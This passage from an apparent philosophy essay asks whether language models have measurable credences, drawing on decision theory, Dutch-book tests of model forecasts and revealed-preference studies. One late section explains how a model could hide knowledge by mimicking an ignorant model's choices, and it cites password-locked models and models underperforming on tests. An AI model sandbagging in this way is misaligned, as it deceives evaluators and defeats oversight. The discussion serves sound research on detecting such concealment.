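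A lottery does not help with another of Elliott's cases, in which a sceptic thinks that nobody should be completely certain of anything, even a tautology. She prefers a sure $90 to a gamble that pays $100 if a tautology is true and costs her $1,000 if it is false. If she is 99% confident of the tautology and values money in proportion to its amount, the gamble is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = $89 to her, so her choice makes sense. But her credences could be those of someone who is certain of tautologies, squeezed into the range from 0.01 to 0.99, and her ordering would then be the same as that person's. The comparativist has to treat the two as having the same credences and call the sceptic's choice irrational.

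Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that answers a question with a probability instead of text. All 4,320 of its answers to yes-or-no questions lay between 0.01 and 0.99. This might mean that the model is never quite certain, or that its makers limited the range of its output. The order of its answers cannot show which explanation is correct, but a series of choices with very large losses might, if the model made choices.

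### Irrational agents and Ramsey's version

Comparativists usually explain ratios of confidence by assuming that an ordering agrees with a probability function, but people's orderings often do not. In one experiment, many participants given a description of a woman called Linda judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. The second claim is true whenever the first is, so no probability function agrees with these participants' orderings. Yet one participant might be slightly more confident of the first claim and another much more confident, and they would presumably bet accordingly.

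The comparativist might take the numbers from the most similar ordering that agrees with a probability function. Elliott replies that such an ordering cannot rank the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, so it misdescribes the opinion that needs explaining. The comparativist might instead limit the theory to perfectly rational agents. But ordinary people have degrees of confidence too, and it would be odd if "twice as confident" meant something different for them than for ideal reasoners.

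Elliott also offers the comparativist some help. He develops a remark of Ramsey's that believing something to degree 2/3 means being as confident of it as of "$P$ or $Q$", where one is equally confident of $P$, $Q$ and $R$ and knows that exactly one of them is true. Here is how the method assigns numbers:

1. Give 1 to the propositions at the top of the agent's ordering and 0 to those at the bottom.
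2. Find $m$ equally ranked propositions that the agent treats as incompatible and that together rank level with a proposition at the top.
3. Give $n/m$ to anything that ranks level with $n$ of them joined by "or".
4. Divide the propositions that now have numbers in the same way. If two equally ranked, incompatible propositions together rank level with one that has 1/2, each gets 1/4.

The main requirement, which Elliott calls R-Coherence, is that the numbers obtained in this way match the ordering. An agent can meet it while violating Scott's axiom and de Finetti's second and third conditions. Elliott constructs an ordering that meets it even though a tautology and a contradiction both get the value 1/2.

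This version can assign numbers to the confidence of some people who misjudge Linda. Suppose someone is as confident that she is a bank teller as that one of two given tickets will win a fair ten-ticket lottery, and as confident that she is a feminist bank teller as that one of three given tickets will win. The method gives these claims 0.2 and 0.3. But suppose this person is also equally confident that she is a feminist bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is not a feminist. These two claims are incompatible and together amount to the claim that she is a bank teller, so the method also gives each of them half of 0.2, which is 0.1. The claim that she is a feminist bank teller then receives both 0.3 and 0.1, and R-Coherence fails.

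Elliott proves that R-Coherence cannot be weakened much. If "or" is to work like addition, and the bottom of the scale is 0, no numbers can preserve all the ratios in an ordering that violates R-Coherence. A comparativist can therefore tolerate a good deal of irrationality, but on her account some people with ordinary confusions will still have no numerical credences.

### Whether one model can be more confident than another

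Developers often compare two systems and report that one is more confident than the other. Suppose model A ranks the man's having kidney disease as exactly as likely as a win for someone holding 60 tickets in a fair lottery of 100, and model B ranks it as exactly as likely as a win for someone holding 40. Each ordering covers only one model's confidence, so neither shows how A's confidence compares with B's.

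Stefánsson makes the comparison possible by assuming that any two rational agents are equally confident of whatever they fully believe, such as a tautology, and equally confident of whatever they believe least. This fixes both ends of the scale for A and B. The disease is 40% of the way down from the top for A and 60% of the way down for B, so A is more confident.

Elliott, in *What is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, objects that the comparison depends almost entirely on this assumption. He imagines someone who ranks every object in a finite universe by mass and then by volume. The whole universe is at the top of both rankings, and an empty object is at the bottom. If we assume that the universe has as much mass as volume, we can conclude that a rock with half the total mass has more mass than a lake with a third of the total volume has volume. This is nonsense, and the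 comparativist has to explain why her own comparison is any better.

She can answer that certainty plays the same role in both models, while mass and volume share no such role. An agent that is certain of a proposition values a gamble on it as highly as the prize itself. Elliott agrees, but points out that every other degree of confidence also plays the same role in both models. An agent with a credence of 0.6 values the gamble at 60% of the way from the value of losing to the value of winning. If playing the same role is enough to equate the ends of the two scales, it is enough to equate every point between them, and the orderings are no longer needed.

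He therefore defines a credence directly by its effect on the value of gambles, using the same ratio of utility differences as Ramsey's method. The units of utility cancel out, so there is no need to compare how much A and B want the prize. Physicists can likewise compare a liquid's refractive index with its relative density because both are ratios without units.

Elliott's objection succeeds against the claim that comparisons alone explain credences. A comparativist can still say that comparisons and preferences together explain credences, but this gives up much of the original theory.

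It also suggests comparing A and B by how they respond to the same stated harms. If A's credence is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, and both weigh the harms as instructed, A should order the test even when a missed case and a needless test are equally bad, but B should order it only when a missed case is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless test. Probes would not avoid the problem of a common scale, because A and B would each need their own probe.

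### Dutch books

De Finetti also gave a practical test of whether probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Li and colleagues describe a system that gives a claim a 0.7 probability of being supported and a 0.6 probability of not being supported. Suppose the system treats these figures as fair prices. A bookmaker sells it a ticket for 70p that pays £1 if the claim is supported, and another for 60p that pays £1 if it is not. The system has spent £1.30 and will get back £1, so it loses 30p either way. If the probabilities had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets instead.

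A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to measure incoherence in fifteen models. They showed each model a share's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked how probable it was that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. With four ranges there are 14 events to ask about, such as "a small rise" or "any fall", and they asked about each one in a separate session. A computer then looked for the bets that would guarantee the largest profit:

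$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_{j}\; \sum_{i} b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, and $b_i$ is the stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The minimum is the bettor's worst result for a given set of stakes, and the computer chooses the stakes that make it as good as possible. This is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly, so the method finds any incoherence among the 14 answers, even before anyone knows what the share price did.

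In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise". The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. At these prices, a bettor could buy a third of a ticket on each of the first two events, sell a third of a ticket on the third, and gain about 0.011 whatever happened.

The largest guaranteed profit is more useful here as a measure of the smallest error that could explain the incoherence. If the profit is 0.15, as it is for the pair 0.7 and 0.6 when the stakes total £1, then making the probabilities coherent requires moving at least one of them by at least 15 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit, about 0.002, which puts its answers about a fifth of a percentage point from a coherent set on average. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, about 0.2, or 20 percentage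 points. The accuracy of the models' forecasts varied much less.

Andrews and Sarkar further tested GPT-OSS-120B by adding a note from the person asking for the forecast. In the most extreme cases, irrelevant details in the note made the model about ten times as incoherent. Even a remark that the person had drunk coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70%, significantly increased its incoherence.

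One of the two most damaging notes gave the person's gut feeling that "the probability" was around 70%. This test is less convincing than the others because each session concerned a different event, so the person favoured a rise in the session about a rise and a fall in the session about a fall. A model that gave some weight to the person's opinion would then contradict itself across sessions without making a mistake in any one of them. The note about the phone battery avoids this problem because the battery level is not evidence about either event.

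Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical each time Andrews and Sarkar repeated the question. But the incoherence almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 events at once, so the model could evidently produce coherent probabilities when it was given the related questions together.

### How the method of asking matters

Zhu and Griffiths reported in 2024 that language models make incoherent probability judgments. Li and colleagues found that the degree of incoherence also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. They used 160 short texts, each of which had exactly one of three labels, and asked both whether a label applied and whether it did *not* apply. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's sums differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, the average difference was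 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers calculated them from the next-token probabilities of "yes" and "no".

The calculation divided the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no", much as Hofweber and colleagues propose. Applied to a statement and its negation, it gave figures that added up to 0.74 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model gave "no" a higher probability than "yes" for both. The probabilities the model stated added up to slightly more than 1. The two methods therefore cannot both be measuring the same coherent credence, and at least some of the incoherence comes from the method of asking.

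Most of these results do not show that a model's *ordering* breaks de Finetti's axioms. If a model gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, the numbers are incoherent, but they rank the statement above its negation, as does any coherent assignment that gives the statement a probability above one half. A comparativist could therefore discard the numbers and keep the ranking.

Li and colleagues also ran a check that bears on the ordering. If a text has the first label, it does not have the second, so "it has the first label" should never be more probable than "it does not have the second". Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen's next-token probabilities did so in 14.5%. These are the same kind of mistake as the one about Linda, and no probability function agrees with an ordering that contains them. A direct test would have the model choose which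 statement in each pair to bet on for the same prize, since its choices might be more or less coherent than the numbers it gives.

### Imperfect credences or none

Incoherence alone does not show that language models lack credences, because people are incoherent too. Participants who get the Linda problem wrong still have degrees of confidence about her, and most philosophers see no contradiction in saying so. A mentalist can treat incoherence as a fault in an agent's credences or in how those credences produce its answers. Comparativists have fewer options, because they hold that a credence has a number only where the agent's ordering of confidence supports one. They can still ascribe less exact credences, or ascribe exact ones only on subjects where the agent's comparisons are coherent.

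The size of the incoherence matters more than its existence. If a model's answers are a fifth of a percentage point from a coherent set, it would be pedantic to cite that gap as a reason to deny that the model is 30% confident. If they are 20 points away, an answer of 30% may be only a rough sign that the model thinks the disease is less likely than not. If the figure also changes when someone mentions something irrelevant, such as a phone battery, there is less reason to think that one stable state produces the answers.

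Coherence is weak evidence that a system has credences. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. When Jev chooses among three labels, its probabilities always add up to 1, but when it answers a separate yes-or-no question about each label, the probabilities add up to 1.14 on average. A program can make any list of numbers add up to 1 by dividing each by the total, whether or not the numbers measure anyone's confidence.

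## Whether choices can separate belief from desire

A choice depends on what an agent wants as well as what it believes, so even perfectly coherent choices may not reveal the agent's credences. Ramsey's method works out credences and utilities together, but only by assuming that a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world. The agent's choices may not show whether that assumption is true.

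If two different credences fit every choice an agent would make, its choices cannot show which credence it has. For a mentalist this is a problem about evidence, since the agent still has a particular credence. Behaviourists hold that an agent's choices constitute its credence, so they face a problem about what credence is, because those choices cannot constitute one of the two credences rather than the other.

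### Two people who choose alike

Suppose the prize is a free taxi ride. Ann has a credence of 1/2 that it will rain, and she values a ride twice as much in the rain as in dry weather. Bob has a credence of 2/3 that it will rain, and he values a ride equally in any weather. If a ride in dry weather has a utility of 1 for both, they value three offers as follows.

| Offer | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
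| A ride if it rains | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 |
| A ride if it stays dry | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 |
| A ride either way | 3/2 | 1 |

Ann's figures are always one and a half times Bob's, so they rank the offers in the same order. If rain also doubles the value of every other prize for Ann, we can't distinguish her from Bob by any choices they make between gambles on the weather.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a philosophical draft, gives the general recipe. Start with an agent that has credences $p(s)$ and a utility $u(x)$ for each outcome $x$. Pick any other probabilities $q(s)$ that are above zero wherever $p(s)$ is, and let the value of an outcome depend on the state $s$ in which it comes:

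$$v(x,s) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x)$$

Multiplying $v(x,s)$ by $q(s)$ gives $p(s)\,u(x)$, so an agent with credences $q$ and utilities $v$ gives every gamble the same expected utility as an agent with credences $p$ and utilities $u$ does. Utilities like $v$ are called state-dependent.

The new credences can also rank the possibilities differently from the old ones. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three possible diagnoses and values a prize equally under each. A second agent with credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 will make the same choices if the prize is worth 2.5 units to it under the first diagnosis, 1 under the second and 0.4 under the third. Both agents prefer a prize on the first diagnosis to the same prize on the third, but only the first agent thinks the first diagnosis is more likely. Savage's same-prize definition therefore misdescribes the second agent's comparative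 confidence as well as its numerical credences, so comparativists who rely on choices face the same problem.

### Changing the rule as well as the numbers

Ann and Bob both maximise expected utility. An observer who doesn't know an agent's decision rule has even more ways to explain its choices.

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda described an agent whose degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. Where an ordinary agent has a credence of $p$, this agent has $9p + 1$. If an ordinary agent has a credence of 0.3 that the 70-year-old man has kidney disease, this agent's degree of belief is 3.7 that he has it and 7.3 that he does not. These add up to 11, so they break the laws of probability. But the agent also uses an unusual decision rule, in which it multiplies the utility of the outcome in each state by its degree of belief in that state, subtracts the utility, and adds up the results. If a missed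 case loses 4 points and a needless test loses 1, leaving the man untested scores 3.7 × (−4) + 4 = −10.8, and testing him scores 7.3 × (−1) + 1 = −6.3. Both figures are nine times the ordinary expected utilities, so the agent orders the test, as an ordinary agent would.

Using the same principle as Stefánsson, Zynda concluded that only what all such descriptions share is real, which leaves little besides the ordering. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reply that the sizes of credences help to explain behaviour. You would hardly need to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 instead of on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The first choice is faster partly because the gap in confidence is larger.

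*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* has a better answer, which is that 3.7 on Zynda's scale may be the same state of mind as 0.3 on the usual one. Hooke's law says that the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance. If physicists recorded distances on a scale where lengths multiply instead of adding, they would have to write the law differently, but springs would behave as before. Similarly, we can convert Zynda's numbers back to probabilities by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9, as long as we also convert the decision rule. The conversion depends only on the number, not on the proposition or what the agent wants. No such formula turns Bob's credences into Ann's. A realist about credence can therefore treat Zynda's agent as an ordinary agent described in unusual units, while maintaining that Ann and Bob really differ.

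Attitudes to risk are harder to dismiss. In some theories of choice, a cautious agent gives the better outcome less weight than its credence would suggest. Suppose an agent squares its credence to get that weight. If it is 55% confident that the man has kidney disease, it will value a bet that pays £100 if he does at 0.55² = 0.30 of the value of a certain £100. A neutral agent with a credence of 0.3 would value the bet the same way. The two would also agree about the opposite bet only if the cautious agent had a credence of 0.84 that the man does *not* have the disease, and its two credences would then add up to 1.39. An observer who assumes coherent credences can rule out the cautious agent in this case, though in other cases the cautious agent's credences can be coherent too. The observer cannot assume coherence with language models, whose stated probabilities often fail to add up to 1.

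### A representation is not yet a state of mind

Meacham and Weisberg use this kind of freedom to argue against the claim that representation theorems show what credences are. A theorem like Savage's proves that an agent with suitable preferences can be described as maximising expected utility, but by itself it gives no reason to think that the description is true of the agent's mind. They point out that a cash machine can be described as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one.

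They illustrate the gap with Sherlock Holmes. Suppose Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while leaving his preferences as they were. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. His preferences still satisfy the axioms, so the theorem assigns him the credences he had before the blow.

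A behaviourist will say that the case is impossible, because anyone with Holmes's preferences has Holmes's credences. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this answer. They reply that it adds to the theorem an assumption connecting preferences to credences, and they ask what kind of assumption this is.

If the claim that people maximise expected utility is empirical, it has to fit the evidence about how they choose, and critics argue that it does not. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Experiments have also found that people systematically violate the theorem's axioms. Anyone who weakens the claim to say that people *roughly* maximise expected utility has to explain why we should not prefer rival theories that predict their choices better. Another defence is that the theorem would give our credences correctly if our preferences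 satisfied the axioms. Nobody has studied people with such preferences, so there is no evidence for this, and it would not cover the credences of people whose preferences violate the axioms.

The assumption could instead be a definition, so that "credence" means whatever the theorem assigns. Then the assumption cannot be false, but it may no longer be about confidence. People who break the axioms would have no credences, and advising anyone to maximise expected utility would make no sense, because everyone with credences would already be doing so.

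David Christensen tried to keep a weaker connection, on which someone who is more confident of one proposition than of another *ought* to prefer winning a prize if the first is true to winning it if the second is, but may fail to. Meacham and Weisberg object that this norm cannot establish that rational credences are probabilities, since credences like those of Zynda's agent also satisfy it. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also sees no guarantee that the probabilities representation theorems construct match an agent's degrees of belief. He wants to start with credences justified by their closeness to the truth and derive norms of preference from them.

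Meacham and Weisberg's argument is strong against anyone who thinks Savage's theorem settles whether choices can separate belief from desire. It is weaker against interpretationists, who never relied on the theorem's axioms and can use whichever theory of choice predicts best. But they then face the problem of the cautious agent. A theory that includes attitudes to risk may ascribe a credence of 0.55 where expected utility theory ascribes 0.3, and if both theories predict a system's choices equally well, interpretationists cannot choose between the credences on predictive grounds.

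### Lotteries and constant prizes

An observer can remove some of these ambiguities by changing what the agent stands to win. One long-standing proposal is to pay out bets in lottery tickets, so that it no longer matters that the agent values each extra pound less than the last. If all the tickets are for the same £100 prize, an agent that maximises expected utility values 40 tickets exactly twice as much as 20.

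Lotteries can also distinguish the cautious agent from the neutral one, because the cautious agent squares the ticket's chance of winning as well as its own credence. It is indifferent between receiving a prize if the man has kidney disease and holding a ticket with a 55% chance of the same prize, whereas the neutral agent is indifferent when the ticket's chance is 30%. The method works only if the agent treats known chances and its own uncertainty alike, and many people do not.

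Neither method distinguishes Ann from Bob. A guaranteed taxi ride is worth 1.5 to Ann, so a lottery ticket with a chance $q$ of winning one is worth $1.5q$ to her. A ride only if it rains is worth 1 to her, so she is indifferent between that and the ticket when $q$ is 2/3, as is Bob.

Assuming that the prize has the same value in every state would separate belief from desire. The assumption is often reasonable. A stranger who bets on whether a man has kidney disease probably values £100 equally whether or not the man is ill. But if the man makes the bet himself, he may value the money more if he is ill, because he will have to pay for treatment, or less, because he will be too unwell to enjoy it.

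It can also be unclear what counts as the same value. Suppose that taxi fares double in the rain, and that Carol is indifferent between winning £20 if it rains and winning £20 if it stays dry. An observer who assumes that £20 is worth the same to her in both cases will infer that her credence in rain is 1/2. Another observer notices that she spends all her money on taxis and assumes that a ride is worth the same to her in both cases. Since £20 buys half as many rides in the rain, that observer infers a credence of 2/3. *State-dependent utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2016) presents a problem that Savage had noticed and describes it as another case of this kind, in which two equivalent representations treat different things as constant.

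They also prove that an observer can find a unique state-dependent utility without assuming that any prize has a constant value, by asking about hypothetical acts in which an imagined experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. In a simple version, the observer asks Ann and Bob to suppose that a machine makes it rain with a chance of 1/3, and then asks whether they would prefer a taxi ride if the machine makes it rain or a ride if it doesn't. Ann is indifferent, because 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1, but Bob prefers the ride in dry weather. The machine replaces their credences about rain with a known chance, so any remaining difference is in what they want.

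Nobody can offer Ann such a machine, so a behaviourist who wants to use this method has to count answers to hypothetical questions as choices. This is a real concession when the subjects are people, because economists can pay them according to what they choose. It is a smaller concession with a language model, which is given nearly all its options as descriptions anyway. The observer must still assume that the model answers using the stated chance of rain instead of its own estimate.

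Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* accepts that many probabilities may fit an agent's preferences and offers an economic reason for picking one of them. That reason can justify a convention, but a mentalist, who takes credences to be real mental states, will still ask whether the convention picks out the agent's actual credence.

### Charity and simplicity

David Lewis thought that behaviour alone could not determine beliefs and desires, which is one reason his interpreter needed further constraints, such as a principle of charity. Roughly, an interpreter should ascribe to a person the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable given that person's history. If Ann has just heard a forecast of a 50% chance of rain, and she dislikes getting wet, a charitable interpreter would favour a credence of 1/2 in rain and an extra liking for taxis in the rain.

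Charity is less helpful with a language model. Its developers know roughly what text it learned from, so they can sometimes say what it would be reasonable for it to believe, but what it would be reasonable for it to want is much harder to say. A developer who wants to know whether a model is overconfident also cannot start by assuming that its confidence fits its evidence. A charitable interpreter can still ascribe errors, but will prefer to explain the model's choices by its desires, and so may mistake bad estimates for strange priorities.

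The other natural suggestion is to prefer the simplest interpretation. Bob's psychology looks simpler than Ann's because he assigns one value to a taxi ride instead of two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity cannot identify the right interpretation when the agent's rationality is also unknown.

They divide an agent into a reward function, which specifies how much it values each action in each state, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows everything the agent would do in every state, so no further observation can help, and has to work out the two parts. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour. Suppose a medical model usually gives sensible advice. Here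 are four explanations that fit everything it does:

- It wants patients to be well and plans sensibly, with a few biases.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this advice whatever the reward function is.
- It wants to give exactly the advice that it gives, and always succeeds.
- It wants patients to be ill, and is as bad at getting what it wants as a sensible planner would be good.

Most people would pick the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any complete explanation allows an observer to work out the agent's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The second and third explanations add only a few lines of code to that description, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The fourth is the first with two minus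 signs added, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the exact size of each bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of their behaviour would have to include how large the effect was for each person and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about length as a conjecture, supported by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The rest of their argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since any explanation can be short in a contrived one.

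Their theorems concern desires, but an agent's false beliefs are part of the planner, so choices leave its credences undetermined in the same way. For example, advice that fits a credence of 0.3 in kidney disease might come from a model whose credence is 0.6 but which has a bias that makes it act on half that credence whenever it advises on kidneys.

People nevertheless often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. An interpretationist can accept this and say that a system has whatever beliefs we would ascribe to it by applying our shared assumptions to its behaviour. Those assumptions work well among people, who have similar needs and weaknesses, but we have less reason to trust them with a language model.

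An observer could also rule out the degenerate explanations by looking inside the agent, just as she could distinguish a model that estimates risks from one that has memorised its advice. Armstrong and Mindermann's result assumes that the observer knows only the agent's behaviour and surroundings, so it does not apply to an observer who can also examine the agent's internal workings.

### Stakes in a prompt

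No reward is known to motivate a language model the way money motivates most people, so researchers have to describe the stakes in the prompt and treat the model's compliance with them as a substitute for desire.

Obedience would serve perfectly well if it were exact. But suppose that one model has a credence of 0.3 that the man has kidney disease and weighs the harms as the prompt tells it to. Another has a credence of 0.46 but treats a missed case as only half as bad as the prompt says. A model orders the test when

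$$\frac{c}{1-c}\times k\,r > 1$$

where $c$ is its credence, $r$ is how many times as bad as a needless test the prompt says a missed case is, and $k$ is the fraction of that ratio the model actually takes to heart. For the obedient model the left-hand side is 3/7 × $r$. For the other it is 6/7 × 1/2 × $r$, which is the same. Both models start ordering the test when $r$ passes 7/3, so varying the stakes, which seemed to be the way to measure a credence, cannot tell them apart.

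To check whether a model obeys, a researcher would need to know its credence already, because the check compares the model's choices with those that follow from the stated harms and that credence.

When a model interacts with other agents, its choices may also depend on what it expects them to do. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which personal gain conflicts with the common good, including one about sharing a limited natural resource. A model that cooperates may care about the other player, may expect a favour in return, or may have misjudged what the other player will do. The researchers therefore fitted the models' preferences together with a set of possible failings, such as looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous action or choosing at random.

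The researchers prompted the models with 24 sets of priorities. The preferences they inferred from the models' choices broadly matched these instructions, though the match varied across models and games. Preferences inferred from one game also helped predict choices in the others, which suggests that the inference captured something stable. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and simple choice tasks did not consistently predict choices in the games. To infer preferences from play, however, the researchers had to assume what each model believed about how its partner would behave, and a wrong assumption could distort the inferred preferences.

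### Fitting the costs of a diagnosis

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, published in May 2026, addresses this problem. The researchers gave four models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. For each patient, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then looked for three costs that would explain each model's decisions: $c_{FP}$ for a false positive, $c_{FN}$ for a false negative and $c_{\text{defer}}$ for deferring.

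If $p$ is the model's credence that the patient has the condition, diagnosing it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, ruling it out has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$, and deferring costs $c_{\text{defer}}$. Suppose $c_{FP} = 1$, $c_{FN} = 4$ and $c_{\text{defer}} = 0.5$. The model should rule the condition out when $p$ is below 0.125, diagnose it when $p$ is above 0.5, and defer in between. An observer who knows $p$ for each patient can infer the ratios between the costs from the two values of $p$ at which the model's choice changes.

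Models do not switch so cleanly, so the researchers assumed that a model usually picks the option with the lowest expected loss, but is more likely to pick another when the difference in expected loss is small. They then found the losses that made the model's actual decisions most probable.

The method requires $p$, so the researchers asked each model for a probability in a separate conversation and used it as a stand-in for the model's credence. To test how much the results depended on these probabilities, they added random noise that moved them by about 10% on average, which changed the typical cost ratios by no more than 2.5%. Averaging five answers to the same question changed the ratios by less than 2%.

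These checks address random error but not a consistent gap between the probabilities a model reports and the ones it acts on. If, for every patient, a model reported odds half as high as the odds it used, its reports could be perfectly steady from one answer to the next, but its choices between the two diagnoses would seem to give a false negative twice the weight it actually did. The researchers also applied earlier tests of whether elicited probabilities fit a model's decisions, and chose the way of asking that did best on them.

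The option with the lowest penalty under the fitted values matched the model's decision in 61% of cases for Llama 4 Scout, 73% for DeepSeek-R1, 75% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 82% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The 82% figure is less impressive than it looks, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, and a high penalty for error easily explains constant deferral.

The researchers also asked each model to describe its own costs. The models usually exaggerated how much worse they treated a false negative than a false positive. Decisions based on these descriptions matched the actual ones in only 24% to 58% of cases. The comparison favoured the fitted costs, which the researchers had chosen to match the same decisions, but 24% is still below the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three options.

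When a model was told which stakes to use, the fitted ratios usually moved towards the ones in the prompt, but they often fell short or went too far, and sometimes moved the wrong way. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model acts on the stakes given in its prompt.

The most revealing result came when the researchers told the model, in one version of the prompt, the probability it had given in the other conversation. An agent that already had that credence would learn nothing about the patient from this, yet the models deferred less and the fit improved, reaching 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

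The researchers interpret this as a change in preferences, with the models becoming more averse to deferring. This assumes that the reported probability was the model's credence all along. The number may instead have had little influence on the model's decisions until the prompt supplied it, in which case the model's belief changed. We cannot tell from the decisions alone which happened.

A similar difficulty affects predictions of a prompt's effect. For prompts that supplied the true probabilities, the researchers first predicted the benefit by changing the model's beliefs and leaving its costs alone. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefits. When they also refitted the costs, the correlation rose to 0.75, but the refitted costs came from the same decisions whose benefit they were predicting. For prompts that specified costs, the correlation was 0.56 before refitting.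 This is better evidence that separating beliefs from preferences can help predict a model's behaviour, because these predictions did not depend on decisions made after the prompt.

### A system that wants to seem ignorant

Inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices is harder when the agent tries to mislead the observer than when the observer is only uncertain about what the agent wants. Suppose a model knows the answer to a four-option question but wants its testers to think it doesn't. It can pick an option at random and be right 25% of the time, as an ignorant model would be.

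Varying the stakes does not expose a model that is concealing what it knows. Suppose the testers give 10 points for a right answer, take away 5 for a wrong one, and give nothing for abstaining. An ignorant model with a one-in-four chance of guessing right expects to lose 1.25 points by guessing, so it abstains. If the testers raise the reward to 20 points, it expects to gain 1.25, so it guesses. The concealing model only has to work out what an ignorant model would do and copy it, giving up points because it wants secrecy more.

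A large enough bribe might get a person to answer truthfully, but a bribe offered in a prompt consists only of words. A careless liar may also score worse than chance by avoiding the right answer, which is how psychologists sometimes detect people who fake memory loss, but a careful liar avoids this mistake.

A behaviourist can answer that the two models would make different choices in some situations. The concealing model might use its knowledge when it thinks that nobody is watching. If so, its credence can still consist in its choices, and the testers merely lack evidence about the choices that matter. But if the model wants to hide its knowledge in every situation it could meet, the behaviourist has to say that it is ignorant, even though it is hiding the answer. A mentalist will take this as a reason to reject behaviourism.

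Evaluators have reported that some models did worse on tests after reading that a high score would have consequences they had been told to avoid. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. These results make concealment a practical concern, but they do not show how often models hide abilities without such prompts or training. Some of the models may also have been following cues in the prompt rather than pursuing an aim of their own.

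The problem can arise without any wish to deceive. In 2021 researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined a system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may represent the theft internally, because that helps it predict what happens next. The researchers want it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" truthfully, so they train it on cases where people know the answer. It could learn to report what it represents, or what a person watching the camera would believe. The two policies give the same answers in every case that people can check, so the training doesn't favour the truthful one.

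This is why researchers look for evidence inside the network. A system that has detected that the diamond is gone differs internally from one that has been misled by the picture, even if both report that the diamond is safe. A researcher who could read that internal state directly would not need to know what the system wants or whom it is trying to please.

Activations may not reveal what a model knows, however. A model that recognises a forbidden topic and immediately picks an option at random never has to work out the answer. Its knowledge would remain in its parameters, and a probe of its activations during the test might find nothing. The researcher could instead train the model briefly on a few correct answers from the same subject. If it can then answer other questions that it had seemed unable to answer, and the training could not have taught it those answers, it probably knew the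 subject already.

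## Whether language models choose as if from one belief

An agent's choices may fit several different credences, or none. Suppose a model tells the doctor that the 70-year-old man has a 30% chance of kidney disease, advises against a test that is worth ordering at any probability above 20%, and then accepts a bet that is worth taking only above 33%. No single probability fits all three answers. If a model usually answered like this, a behaviourist would have to conclude that it has no credence about the man, because a credence, on that view, consists in a consistent pattern of choice. A mentalist could still say that the model has a credence and expresses it badly, though its answers would then be poor evidence of what the credence is.

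### Bets against stated confidence

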